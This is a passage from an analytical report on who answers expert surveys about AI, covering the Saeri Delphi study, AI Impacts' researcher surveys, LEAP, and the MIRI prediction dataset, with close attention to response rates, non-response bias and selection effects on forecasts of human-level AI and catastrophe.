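*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest large-scale counterpart to the Lancaster study. It reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 panellists in 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. Unlike the Lancaster study, it had entry requirements. Panellists needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a university, or at least three substantive publications on AI risk and governance. Of the panellists, 228 met both conditions.

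The researchers found their panellists in four ways:

- emails to a database of conference attendees, authors and people whom colleagues had recommended
- nominations by participants
- a public form on which people could put themselves forward
- approaches through professional networks

They could calculate a response rate only for the people they invited from the database and the nominations. Of those 826 people, 163 (20%) completed the survey, about double the rate of Elon's latest wave. The other 109 respondents, 40% of the panel, came through the form or the professional networks, where nobody knows how many people saw the invitation without responding.

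Of the 227 panellists who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations, 13% at companies that don't build frontier AI and 5% in government. Nine people, or 4%, worked at frontier AI companies. These figures don't distinguish between fields such as computer science and law. When choosing their specialities, 60% of panellists claimed expertise in the lack of transparency of AI systems and 57% in failures of governance, which suggests a mix of technical and policy people.

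Saeri and colleagues kept answers anonymous within the panel but let participants choose whether to be named in print. The paper has 188 authors, many of them panellists, who thank more than 50 other participants by name. The rest chose not to be named. Feedback between rounds sometimes included an AI-generated summary of the panellists' comments.

Panellists estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would cause in the five years to 2030 by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The average estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the risks, assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%.

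"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a global loss of privacy or several other harms. A panellist who expected a very expensive wave of cybercrime and one who expected a pandemic could therefore give the same answer. Combining the figures for different risks would also be a mistake, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. If eighteen risks of 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%.

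Panellists rated the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Environmental harm had the fewest raters and was one of only five risks that stayed above 10% when the panel assumed sensible countermeasures, so this prominent finding is based on the ratings of an eighth of the study's 272 experts. Limiting the raters in this way keeps out uninformed guesses, but it may also raise the estimates, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, because people tend to specialise in dangers they take seriously.

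All 272 respondents did answer one question, about which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 27% picked it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although the specialists who rated its severity had ranked it twentieth.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of its employees are among the authors. The researchers say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

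### What an open invitation does to the answers

These panels all relied on volunteers, so non-response bias could be large. Someone who is alarmed or thrilled by AI has more reason to complete a questionnaire about it than someone who thinks the subject is overblown.

A small difference in how willing optimists and pessimists are to reply can change a survey's result. Suppose the 10,000 people whom Elon and Pew invited in 2018 had been evenly divided between the two groups. If 12% of the optimists and 7% of the pessimists had replied, the organisers would have received 600 optimistic answers and 350 pessimistic ones, or 63% optimistic, the figure they reported. There's no evidence that this happened, but the organisers couldn't have detected it, because they didn't know the views of the 9,000 who didn't reply.

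The format requested probably also affects who replies. For the 2025 wave, Elon University suggested an essay of 500 to 1,000 words in the style of a newspaper opinion piece. A consultant who writes such pieces for a living could do this quickly and get some publicity, while an engineer at an AI company might need an employer's permission.

Elon University encouraged people to pass the survey link on, which makes the panels even harder to describe. Its researchers acknowledge that this may have had a small "snowball" effect. Some respondents may never have been on the invitation list, so any response rate for these surveys is approximate.

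The organisers are open about most of this. Elon University calls its canvassings "non-scientific" because they use non-random samples. Saeri and colleagues write that their panel is "not perfectly representative of the expert population" and that people who nominate themselves for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. They add that their panellists are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Such warnings usually appear in the methods section, and headlines leave them out.

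The panels also share members. Glenn answered Elon's canvassings in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and Barry Chudakov, a consultant and futurist, answered those three and the one in 2018. Daniel Schiff, a governance researcher at Purdue University, is in Elon's lists for 2023 and 2025 and co-wrote the AI-risk Delphi. These are only a few people among hundreds of respondents, but two panels that reach the same conclusion may not be independent confirmations of it.

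### Questions about consequences

Most of the questions on these panels ask how AI will affect people's privacy, jobs, relationships, resilience or sense of self. These questions are worth asking, and a philosopher or a schoolteacher may have as much to contribute as a programmer. But few of the answers can ever be checked. For example, nobody will be able to measure in 2035 whether the essence of being human changed mostly for the better.

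The AI-risk Delphi is easier to check than the others because it gives probabilities and a deadline. Analysts could count deaths and financial losses in 2030, but they would have to agree on how much of the harm AI caused. Someone would also have to judge whether any harm to democracy or privacy was catastrophic.

The American forecasting group TechCast Global instead asks its panel of roughly 100 to 130 experts to estimate the year in which a technology will come into general use. Each forecast can eventually be checked, although whoever scores it has some choice about when a technology has reached "general use". TechCast's membership overlaps with that of the other panels. For example, the futurist Jonathan Kolber, a TechCast member, also answered Rainie and Anderson's questions in 2023.

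| Panel | Invited | Answered | Who they were | Names | Main question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon University and Pew, 2018 | More than 10,000 | 979 | Technologists, business and policy leaders, researchers, activists | Respondent's choice | Will most people be better off in 2030? |
| Elon, 2023 | 2,000 | 328 (231 on AGI) | 33% professors or teachers, 17% research scientists, 14% futurists or consultants, 9% technology developers or administrators | Respondent's choice | What will AI's effects be by 2040? |
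| Elon, 2025 | More than 2,000 | 301 | Academics, executives, consultants, technologists, writers | Respondent's choice | How will AI change being human by 2035? |
| Elon, 2026 | More than 4,000 | 386 | Academics, consultants, policy specialists, technologists, AI researchers | Respondent's choice | How will people cope with a larger role for AI? |
| The Millennium Project, AGI leaders | Unknown | About 25 interviewed, 30 "documented" | AGI experts and "thought leaders" | Views collected from known individuals | What issues does AGI raise? |
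| The Millennium Project, real-time Delphi, 2023 | Unknown (open invitation) | 229 of 338 who signed in | Futurists, diplomats, lawyers, AGI experts | Participants listed unless they declined, answers unsigned | Which rules and institutions should govern AGI? |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 826, plus open channels | 272 | AI risk specialists, 45% at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies (of those who gave an employer) | Participants' choice, answers unsigned | How likely and how severe are 24 risks by 2030? |

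## Who answers the surveys of AI researchers?

AI researchers are easier to find than futurists because their names are on their papers, and most large surveys now start from lists of conference authors. But in the best-known early poll, about two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that the pollsters had organised or hosted.

### Four groups and 170 answers

Two philosophers at Oxford University, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, ran the poll reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wanted a broader range of opinion than earlier polls had collected at single events. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, for example, 41% of 123 participants thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said machines never would. Three years later, 21 people at a conference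 on artificial general intelligence answered a different question, and gave even odds of a machine doing Nobel-quality research by 2045.

Müller and Bostrom emailed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They used the easier definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to match people at most professions but not at every task. They also asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if such a machine existed.

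| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year for even odds of HLMI | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
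| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The AGI conference participants were a fifth of the people invited but gave 42% of the answers. Almost half the invitations went to the Greek association, whose members gave only 15%. The method of contact probably explains some of the difference. Müller and Bostrom announced the poll at the AGI meeting and sent it out about ten days later, but they could reach the Greek researchers only through a mailing list.

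The overall median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's. Without that group, it would have been between 2048 and 2050. The figure for existential catastrophe depends even more on who replied. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the average from 18% to about 12%. Even this weighting assumes that the 26 Greek researchers who replied think like the 224 who didn't.

The total of 170 may also be slightly too high. People who belonged to two groups received only one questionnaire, but Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in both.

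### From two conferences to six venues

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, drew their respondents from a single list instead of a mixture of groups. In 2016 they contacted all 1,634 researchers they could reach who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied.

The researchers also defined HLMI more strictly, as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points on a forecast, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. On the average curve, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061. Müller and Bostrom reported a median instead, which is another reason comparisons between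 the two surveys are rough.

Inviting everyone on an author list stops organisers from filling a sample with their own acquaintances, but the sample still depends on who is on the list. In 2016, 82% of the respondents worked in academia. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations didn't predict respondents' forecasts. So a survey that invited only eminent researchers might have produced much the same date, while one with a different mix of countries could have moved it by decades.

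Baobao Zhang, a co-author of the 2016 study, led another survey of authors from the same two conferences in 2019. About 17% of those invited responded, or 524 people, and they gave a 50% chance that machines could do almost every human task by 2060. Her team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their views were similar to those of the newly invited researchers. One paper from this survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reports that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from just under half in 2016. The question defined safety broadly, to include making systems more robust, so people could agree without fearing a catastrophe.

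AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeated the 2016 survey three times. It invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML again in 2022. For the 2023 survey, it also invited authors from the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and from the Journal of Machine Learning Research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 people who took part.

| Survey | Authors invited from | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI by |
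|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Two conferences | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Two conferences | About 3,000 | 524 | 17% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Two conferences | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | About 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Five conferences and a journal | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 |

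The date hardly moved for six years, then came 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between those two surveys, but AI Impacts also changed which authors it surveyed in 2023. The 2024 survey used the same six venues as the 2023 survey, and the date came another five years closer, so new venues can't explain that part of the change.

The surveys have grown since 2016, but the response rate has fallen by half, so the number of respondents alone is a misleading measure of how much they have improved.

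### The current figure

The latest date, 2042, comes from a survey that AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were about 21 months old by then, and respondents had seen none of the AI systems released in 2025 or 2026.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations for the survey to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and removed nearly a quarter of them because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Presumably many of the unanswered invitations had also gone to the wrong people, so the response rate among eligible researchers is uncertain, though it may still be close to 10%.

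The 2042 date is for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked in the same survey when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098, 56 years later. A headline that gives only one of these dates leaves out that gap. The researchers don't know why the gap is so wide, although differences in wording probably contribute.

The most quoted result is the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Concern probably rose, but by less than the medians suggest, because medians can jump when most people answer in round numbers. Across the three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. If the share had been 49%, the median would have been below 10%. In 2023, the share was between 38% and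 51%, depending on how AI Impacts asked the question.

AI Impacts calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but by its own count its 2023 survey had more respondents. So did *Visions, values, voices*, a summer 2024 survey by a team at University College London (UCL) that drew more than 4,000 responses.

### What the missing answers could hide

Large samples reduce chance error in these surveys, as they do in Elon University's canvassings. They also let AI Impacts put many of its questions to random subsets of respondents and compare different wordings without lengthening the survey.

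Inviting more people to a survey does not reduce non-response bias. If worried researchers are twice as likely to reply as unworried ones, inviting ten times as many people produces ten times as many answers with the same bias.

The bias could be large. In the 2016 survey, 21.5% of the people invited replied. If 60% of those who replied held a certain view, they would make up about 13% of everyone invited. The true figure for the whole group could then be anywhere from 13%, if nobody who didn't reply shared the view, to about 91%, if all of them did. The replies alone can't narrow this range. For a result of 51% with a 10% response rate, as in 2024, the range runs from about 5% to 95%.

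Only a bizarre pattern of replies would produce these extremes. But response rates only slightly further apart than the 12% and 7% imagined earlier for the 2018 canvassing could still make the results misleading. If only a third of the researchers invited in 2024 saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, and 15% of that third replied compared with 7% of everyone else, they would make up about half of the respondents.

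### How the researchers looked for bias

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare the 2016 respondents with 399 randomly chosen people who hadn't replied. The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin, which rules out a large bias from those characteristics. But you can't tell from a CV whether someone is worried about AI, and Grace and colleagues acknowledged that the groups might differ in ways they hadn't measured.

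*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. Grace gave more detail in 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But only about one in ten of the invited researchers were women, so they would make up about 6.6% of respondents instead of 10%. Their underrepresentation therefore can't distort the overall percentages by more than a few points.

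People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI earlier than others did and gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment. Their lower participation therefore biased the survey toward later dates and less concern, the opposite of the bias critics usually suspect.

AI Impacts kept its invitation vague so that people's views on risk wouldn't affect whether they replied. In 2023 it described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention danger. It also paid respondents (Grace mentions payments of $50) and sent many reminders. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anyone left when the questions about extinction appeared.

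The most useful check compared respondents who had seldom thought about the subject with the whole sample. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Only 10.3% said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, which Grace treats as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety.

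This is good evidence that a small group of campaigners didn't create the result. It's weaker evidence that the result is unbiased, because it leaves out researchers who find such surveys silly and delete the email. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up around 10% of those who didn't reply, though she doubts the number is that high. The agreement between the two medians is also less striking because both groups could have chosen 5% as a popular round number.

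### What critics still object to

In early 2024 many news outlets reported the 2023 survey's median answer of 5% as the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was one of the critical replies. Some complaints were mistaken. AI Impacts had assigned each respondent one of three similar versions of the main extinction question, and only about a quarter answered the version that covered the next hundred years. Some readers probably concluded, wrongly, that the rest had skipped the subject.

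The objection to the response rate is more serious. Grace (2024) presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. One reader replied that researchers who weren't concerned about AI might never have opened the survey and would probably have answered it differently. Grace responded that the invitation hadn't described the topic that specifically. She also asked how the reader knew that most researchers were unconcerned, and why that impression should be less biased than a survey.

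The reader suggested drawing a random sample of about 4,000 people and paying each respondent around $100. Getting 2,000 answers from 4,000 people would leave far less room for bias than getting 2,778 from 20,000. But Grace replied that AI Impacts had already tried offering $100 and that, if anything, fewer people had responded.

The response rate isn't unusually low for such surveys. Grace cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% when organisers invited more than 20,000 people. The larger UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which was comparing a rival's work with its own. These comparisons suggest that the AI Impacts surveys are fairly well run for their type, but a typical response rate can still leave a serious bias.

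The UCL team also got a very different result on what worries researchers. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Both results could be accurate, since a researcher may see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still mention misinformation when asked what worries her most.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. A perfect response rate wouldn't solve this problem, because sceptics may have gone into other fields and so never been asked.

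### Researchers who don't publish

A list of authors also misses people who work on AI without publishing. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced AI, because those companies have been publishing less at the six venues.

Researchers at AI companies may well hold different views from academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI's abilities. If the same split exists in the wider field, a survey with more company researchers would probably give earlier dates than 2042.

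Interviewing company researchers would not necessarily give better answers. They see unreleased systems, which is an advantage, but many of them also own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. And 25 interviews can show that researchers disagree, but not how much.

Collections of statements by company insiders have the same weakness as the Lancaster panel. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade found its interviewees through its contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative because too many come from safety teams. Unlike the Lancaster futurists, they gave their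 names.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public to compare their answers with the experts'.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes LEAP as tracking "top AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists" and strong forecasters. Choosing "top" people takes judgement, whereas anyone with a paper at one of the selected conferences qualifies for the AI Impacts list. Selecting by judgement lets LEAP include company staff who no longer publish, as well as economists, who may know more than programmers about how quickly businesses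 adopt new tools. But LEAP's "median expert" is the middle person in a mix of professions, so changing the proportions could change the median.

The panel's members disagree widely. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical puzzles, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30% or less.

LEAP asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

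Headlines can easily leave out the condition "assuming that happened". Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and picks 2050 as the midpoint if it does arrive, is giving only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their date for even odds would be later. The gap between LEAP and the AI Impacts date of 2042 is therefore wider than eight years, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and its answers are more recent. Some of the gap may come from the requirement that most panellists agree.

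That requirement has caused one misunderstanding. In 2025 the institute asked its panel about a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 and reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. Readers objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the institute corrected its report. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to what had happened. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it could have answered 23% without believing that rapid progress had a 23% chance of happening.

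On questions like these, panellists both make the forecast and help decide whether it came true. If the institute replaced half of its economists with engineers before 2030, the same events could lead to a different verdict.

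## Do futurists, AI researchers and software engineers give different dates?

In the best-known comparison of these groups, futurists expected human-level AI about twenty years earlier than most AI researchers did. But the comparison included only six predictions by futurists, and its dates came from statements people had chosen to make in public, not from a survey. It had no separate category for software engineers.

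### Six futurists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, paid two researchers to search the literature for predictions of human-level AI. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts later cut the collection from 95 dated predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and several other kinds of doubtful entry. It then sorted the predictors by profession and published a median for each group in *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

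| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year | Predictions before 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 8 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 0 | – |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 7 | 1988 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 3 | 2036 |

The overall median since 2000 is 2042, but it depends heavily on how many people from each group happened to speak up.

The figure for "others" is especially unreliable. When AI Impacts compared the same group with survey respondents, it used 2062 instead of 2101 and didn't explain the difference. The median of six answers, listed in order, can be any year between the third and the fourth, so both figures might be defensible if those two answers were decades apart.

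The sorting was also "quick and imprecise", according to *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015). A colleague of Grace's assigned people to groups from what he knew about them and some googling, and he probably knew some of their predictions already. Grace suspected that he might have been more likely to call someone a futurist if they sounded confident about futuristic technology. If so, the futurists' early date would partly result from how he sorted people.

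The table also doesn't show when each person made their prediction. The predictions since 2000 were made over at least 12 years, so two people who both said "in thirty years" could appear more than a decade apart. AI Impacts hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers had simply made their predictions earlier. Before 2000, the AI researchers gave much earlier dates than the futurists, at least partly because many of them were writing in the field's first decades.

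Few of the predictors had named a year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance, so AI Impacts inferred one from their statements. It used the earliest year by which a statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. A prediction of AI "in about 2045" was recorded as 2045. But if someone was asked whether AI would arrive by 2060 and said yes, AI Impacts recorded 2060, even if that person privately expected it by 2020.

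### Why public statements are not survey answers

Survey organisers contact people whether or not they have anything exciting to say, whereas public predictions come only from people who decided to make them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why people who make public predictions tend to name early dates.

People who expect human-level AI in ten years have a more urgent reason to write about it than people who expect it in a hundred, and publishers have more reason to be interested. Early dates are also easier to find. If ten people write books about life in 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 are likely to mention it, so anyone who searches the books for predictions will miss the later dates.

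The people who compile predictions can make this worse. Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be mistaken for a human in conversation. The original MIRI collection counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's.

Surveys have these problems to a lesser degree than public statements do. Most people agree to take part before they see the questions, and an anonymous answer takes little time and brings no publicity. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements from similar groups, about half of the surveys gave later dates and the rest gave roughly the same ones. For example, the median date was 2040 among participants surveyed at a 2009 AGI conference and 2033 in AGI researchers' public statements. AI Impacts put the typical difference at about a decade on one page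 and at less than a decade on another.

AGI researchers also give earlier dates than other AI researchers in surveys, but the size of the gap varies. It was 18 years in the public statements. Müller and Bostrom asked everyone in their poll the same question, and the AGI conference participants gave a date only ten years earlier than the most-cited AI authors did. In interviews by the writer Alexander Kruel, the gap was 31 years (2031 versus 2062).

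### The misread spreadsheet column

For a while, the MIRI collection seemed to show that expertise made no difference. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the original 95 predictions to a single year and compared 62 by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts". Predictions that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years made up 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others. Graphs of the two groups' predictions looked almost identical to each other and to a graph of 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody seemed to be an expert at predicting when AI would arrive.

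Grace found a mistake in this analysis and described it on the AI Impacts blog. The public spreadsheet had eight columns for how each prediction had been reached, with headings such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority", but it didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken the "expert authority" column for a list of experts. In that column, 62 predictions were marked and 33 were unmarked, the same numbers as in their paper.

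The column seems to have marked predictions that relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, no matter who made them. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date, such as the leading AGI theorist Marcus Hutter, therefore counted as a non-expert, while a magazine journalist who relied on experts' opinions, such as Brad Darrach, counted as an expert. Kurzweil and four other people were in both groups because they had justified their dates only some of the time.

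Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. Armstrong then reanalysed AI Impacts' edited data using its four groups, and counted the predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead and those that fell more than 75 years ahead.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
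| All | 36% | 22% |

These groups clearly predict differently, but the percentages are less precise than they look. The 13% for "others" is probably one person out of eight, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He still thought that every group except "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. This range is convenient for forecasters because it's near enough to interest people but far enough away that few will remember to check the prediction.

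The correction removed the evidence that experts and non-experts give the same dates, but it provided no evidence that the experts' dates are better. Even if the original result had been right, it would have been weak evidence against expertise because, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes, laypeople might get their dates from experts.

### When the non-experts are earlier

People outside the field gave the latest dates in the MIRI collection. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, reported the opposite in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018). In early 2017, he surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of an article on The Conversation about a computer that had beaten leading poker players. He asked all of them about the easier version of HLMI, which Müller and Bostrom had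 used.

| Chance of HLMI | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers of the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The latest year respondents could choose was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". The experts' 90% dates therefore depend on how Walsh converted "after 2100" into a year, but the 50% dates don't.

Walsh had suspected that AI researchers who didn't specialise in AGI would be more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and the experts he surveyed were. Müller and Bostrom's overall date of 2040 was almost the same as the date Walsh got from a newspaper-style readership.

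Before they gave dates, respondents judged which of 70 occupations were likely to be automated within two decades. The AI experts chose 31 on average, the robotics experts 29 and the readers between 36 and 37. The groups disagreed most about economists, whose jobs 39% of the readers and 12% of the experts thought were at risk. For technical writers, the figures were 54% and 31%. Language models have since made the readers' answer on technical writers look more reasonable, though the two decades don't end until 2037.

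The readers weren't a random sample of the public. They had just read about a striking success for AI in an article that then introduced an earlier study of automation. That study had classified 37 of the same 70 occupations as at risk, and the readers' median was also 37.

A larger survey suggests that Walsh's result wasn't just a product of the article. In 2018, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the median respondent gave a 54% chance of this by 2028. When GovAI combined the answers using the method that Grace and colleagues had used for AI researchers, the public gave even odds by 2026 and the researchers by 2061. The researchers' survey used a stricter definition, but an earlier GovAI pilot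 with different wording also found that the public expected AI early. The 54% may partly reflect people who had no idea and chose a number near the middle.

Both results can be right because "non-expert" covers different kinds of people, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. The six "others" in the MIRI collection were people outside AI and futurism who had published an opinion on when human-level AI would come. At least some such people speak up because they think the enthusiasts are wrong. Walsh's readers had clicked on a story about AI and followed a link. GovAI's respondents had probably never published anything on the subject.

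Academics in other fields may also give different forecasts from AI experts. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collected forecasts about computer systems with minds of their own. The median was 50% among experts in AI research and policy but 35% among experts in philosophy, science and social science. The AI experts guessed their own group's median too low, at 32% on average, so an expert's account of what the field thinks may be far off.

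### How optimists can fill a field

People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it. This could make a field's average date too early even if every member is honest and nobody is unusually bad at guessing.

Suppose a large group of students guess how many years away human-level AI is. Their guesses follow a normal distribution with an average of 40 years and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of them guess between 25 and 55. Suppose also that the average is correct, and that everyone who guesses less than 40 goes into AI while everyone else chooses another career.

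The AI field then consists of the lower half of the bell curve. The average forecast in that half is about 0.8 standard deviations below the middle, or 40 − 15 × 0.8 = 28 years. The average forecast among the people who stayed out is 52 years. A survey of both groups would show a gap of 24 years, although neither group knows anything that the other doesn't.

Polling more AI researchers wouldn't help, because a perfect survey of the field would still give an average of 28 years. The bias grows as the filter gets stricter. If only students who guessed less than 25 years went into AGI research, the researchers' average would be about 17 years. If everyone who guessed less than 55 years joined the field, the average would be about 36 years, only four years too early.

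The students in this example may all have reasoned well. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* argues that the same thing happens even when experts are perfectly rational and share the same values and starting assumptions, as long as they saw different evidence before choosing a field. Only those who happened to see encouraging evidence join the field.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes that this effect has probably made AI researchers' dates too early, perhaps by decades. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, so pooling them wouldn't remove the bias. AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups in the MIRI collection as a rough upper limit on the bias. For AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers, that limit would be about two decades.

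But the gaps could have other causes, and Grace considered two besides selection. AGI researchers might underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people in many fields do. Or they might be right, because their work lets them see what's coming before others hear about it. The last explanation is a reason to listen to AGI researchers more, while the other two are reasons to listen to them less. Grace checked whether the shapes of the groups' curves could distinguish between the explanations and decided that all three fitted.

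The Walsh and GovAI surveys make it unlikely that selection is the full explanation. If it were, AI researchers should expect human-level AI sooner than the general public does, but in both surveys they expected it decades later. Working in the field may teach people how often promising methods fall short, which could more than offset the optimism that drew them to it. Selection explains differences within AI more convincingly, because someone who doubts that AGI is possible can easily work on medical imaging instead.

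Forecasts can also differ more within a profession than between professions. In the 2016 survey, there was a 44-year gap between AI researchers educated in Asia and those educated in North America. No one has a good explanation of how selection by optimism would produce that gap.

### What software engineers expect

There isn't enough evidence to compare software engineers' dates with those of the other groups. AI Impacts didn't separate software engineers from other groups in the MIRI collection, and Walsh didn't survey them as a group.

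GovAI's survey comes closest, because it reports separate results for the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering.

| Median chance of HLMI by | With a computer science or engineering degree (195) | Without one (1,805) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 54% |
| 2038 | 70% | 70% |
| 2068 | 73% | 88% |

The graduates were slightly more cautious about 2028 and much more cautious about 2068, but far more optimistic than the AI researchers of 2016. Not all of them were software engineers. The group would include civil engineers and people who studied computing decades ago but now work in another field, but not self-taught programmers.

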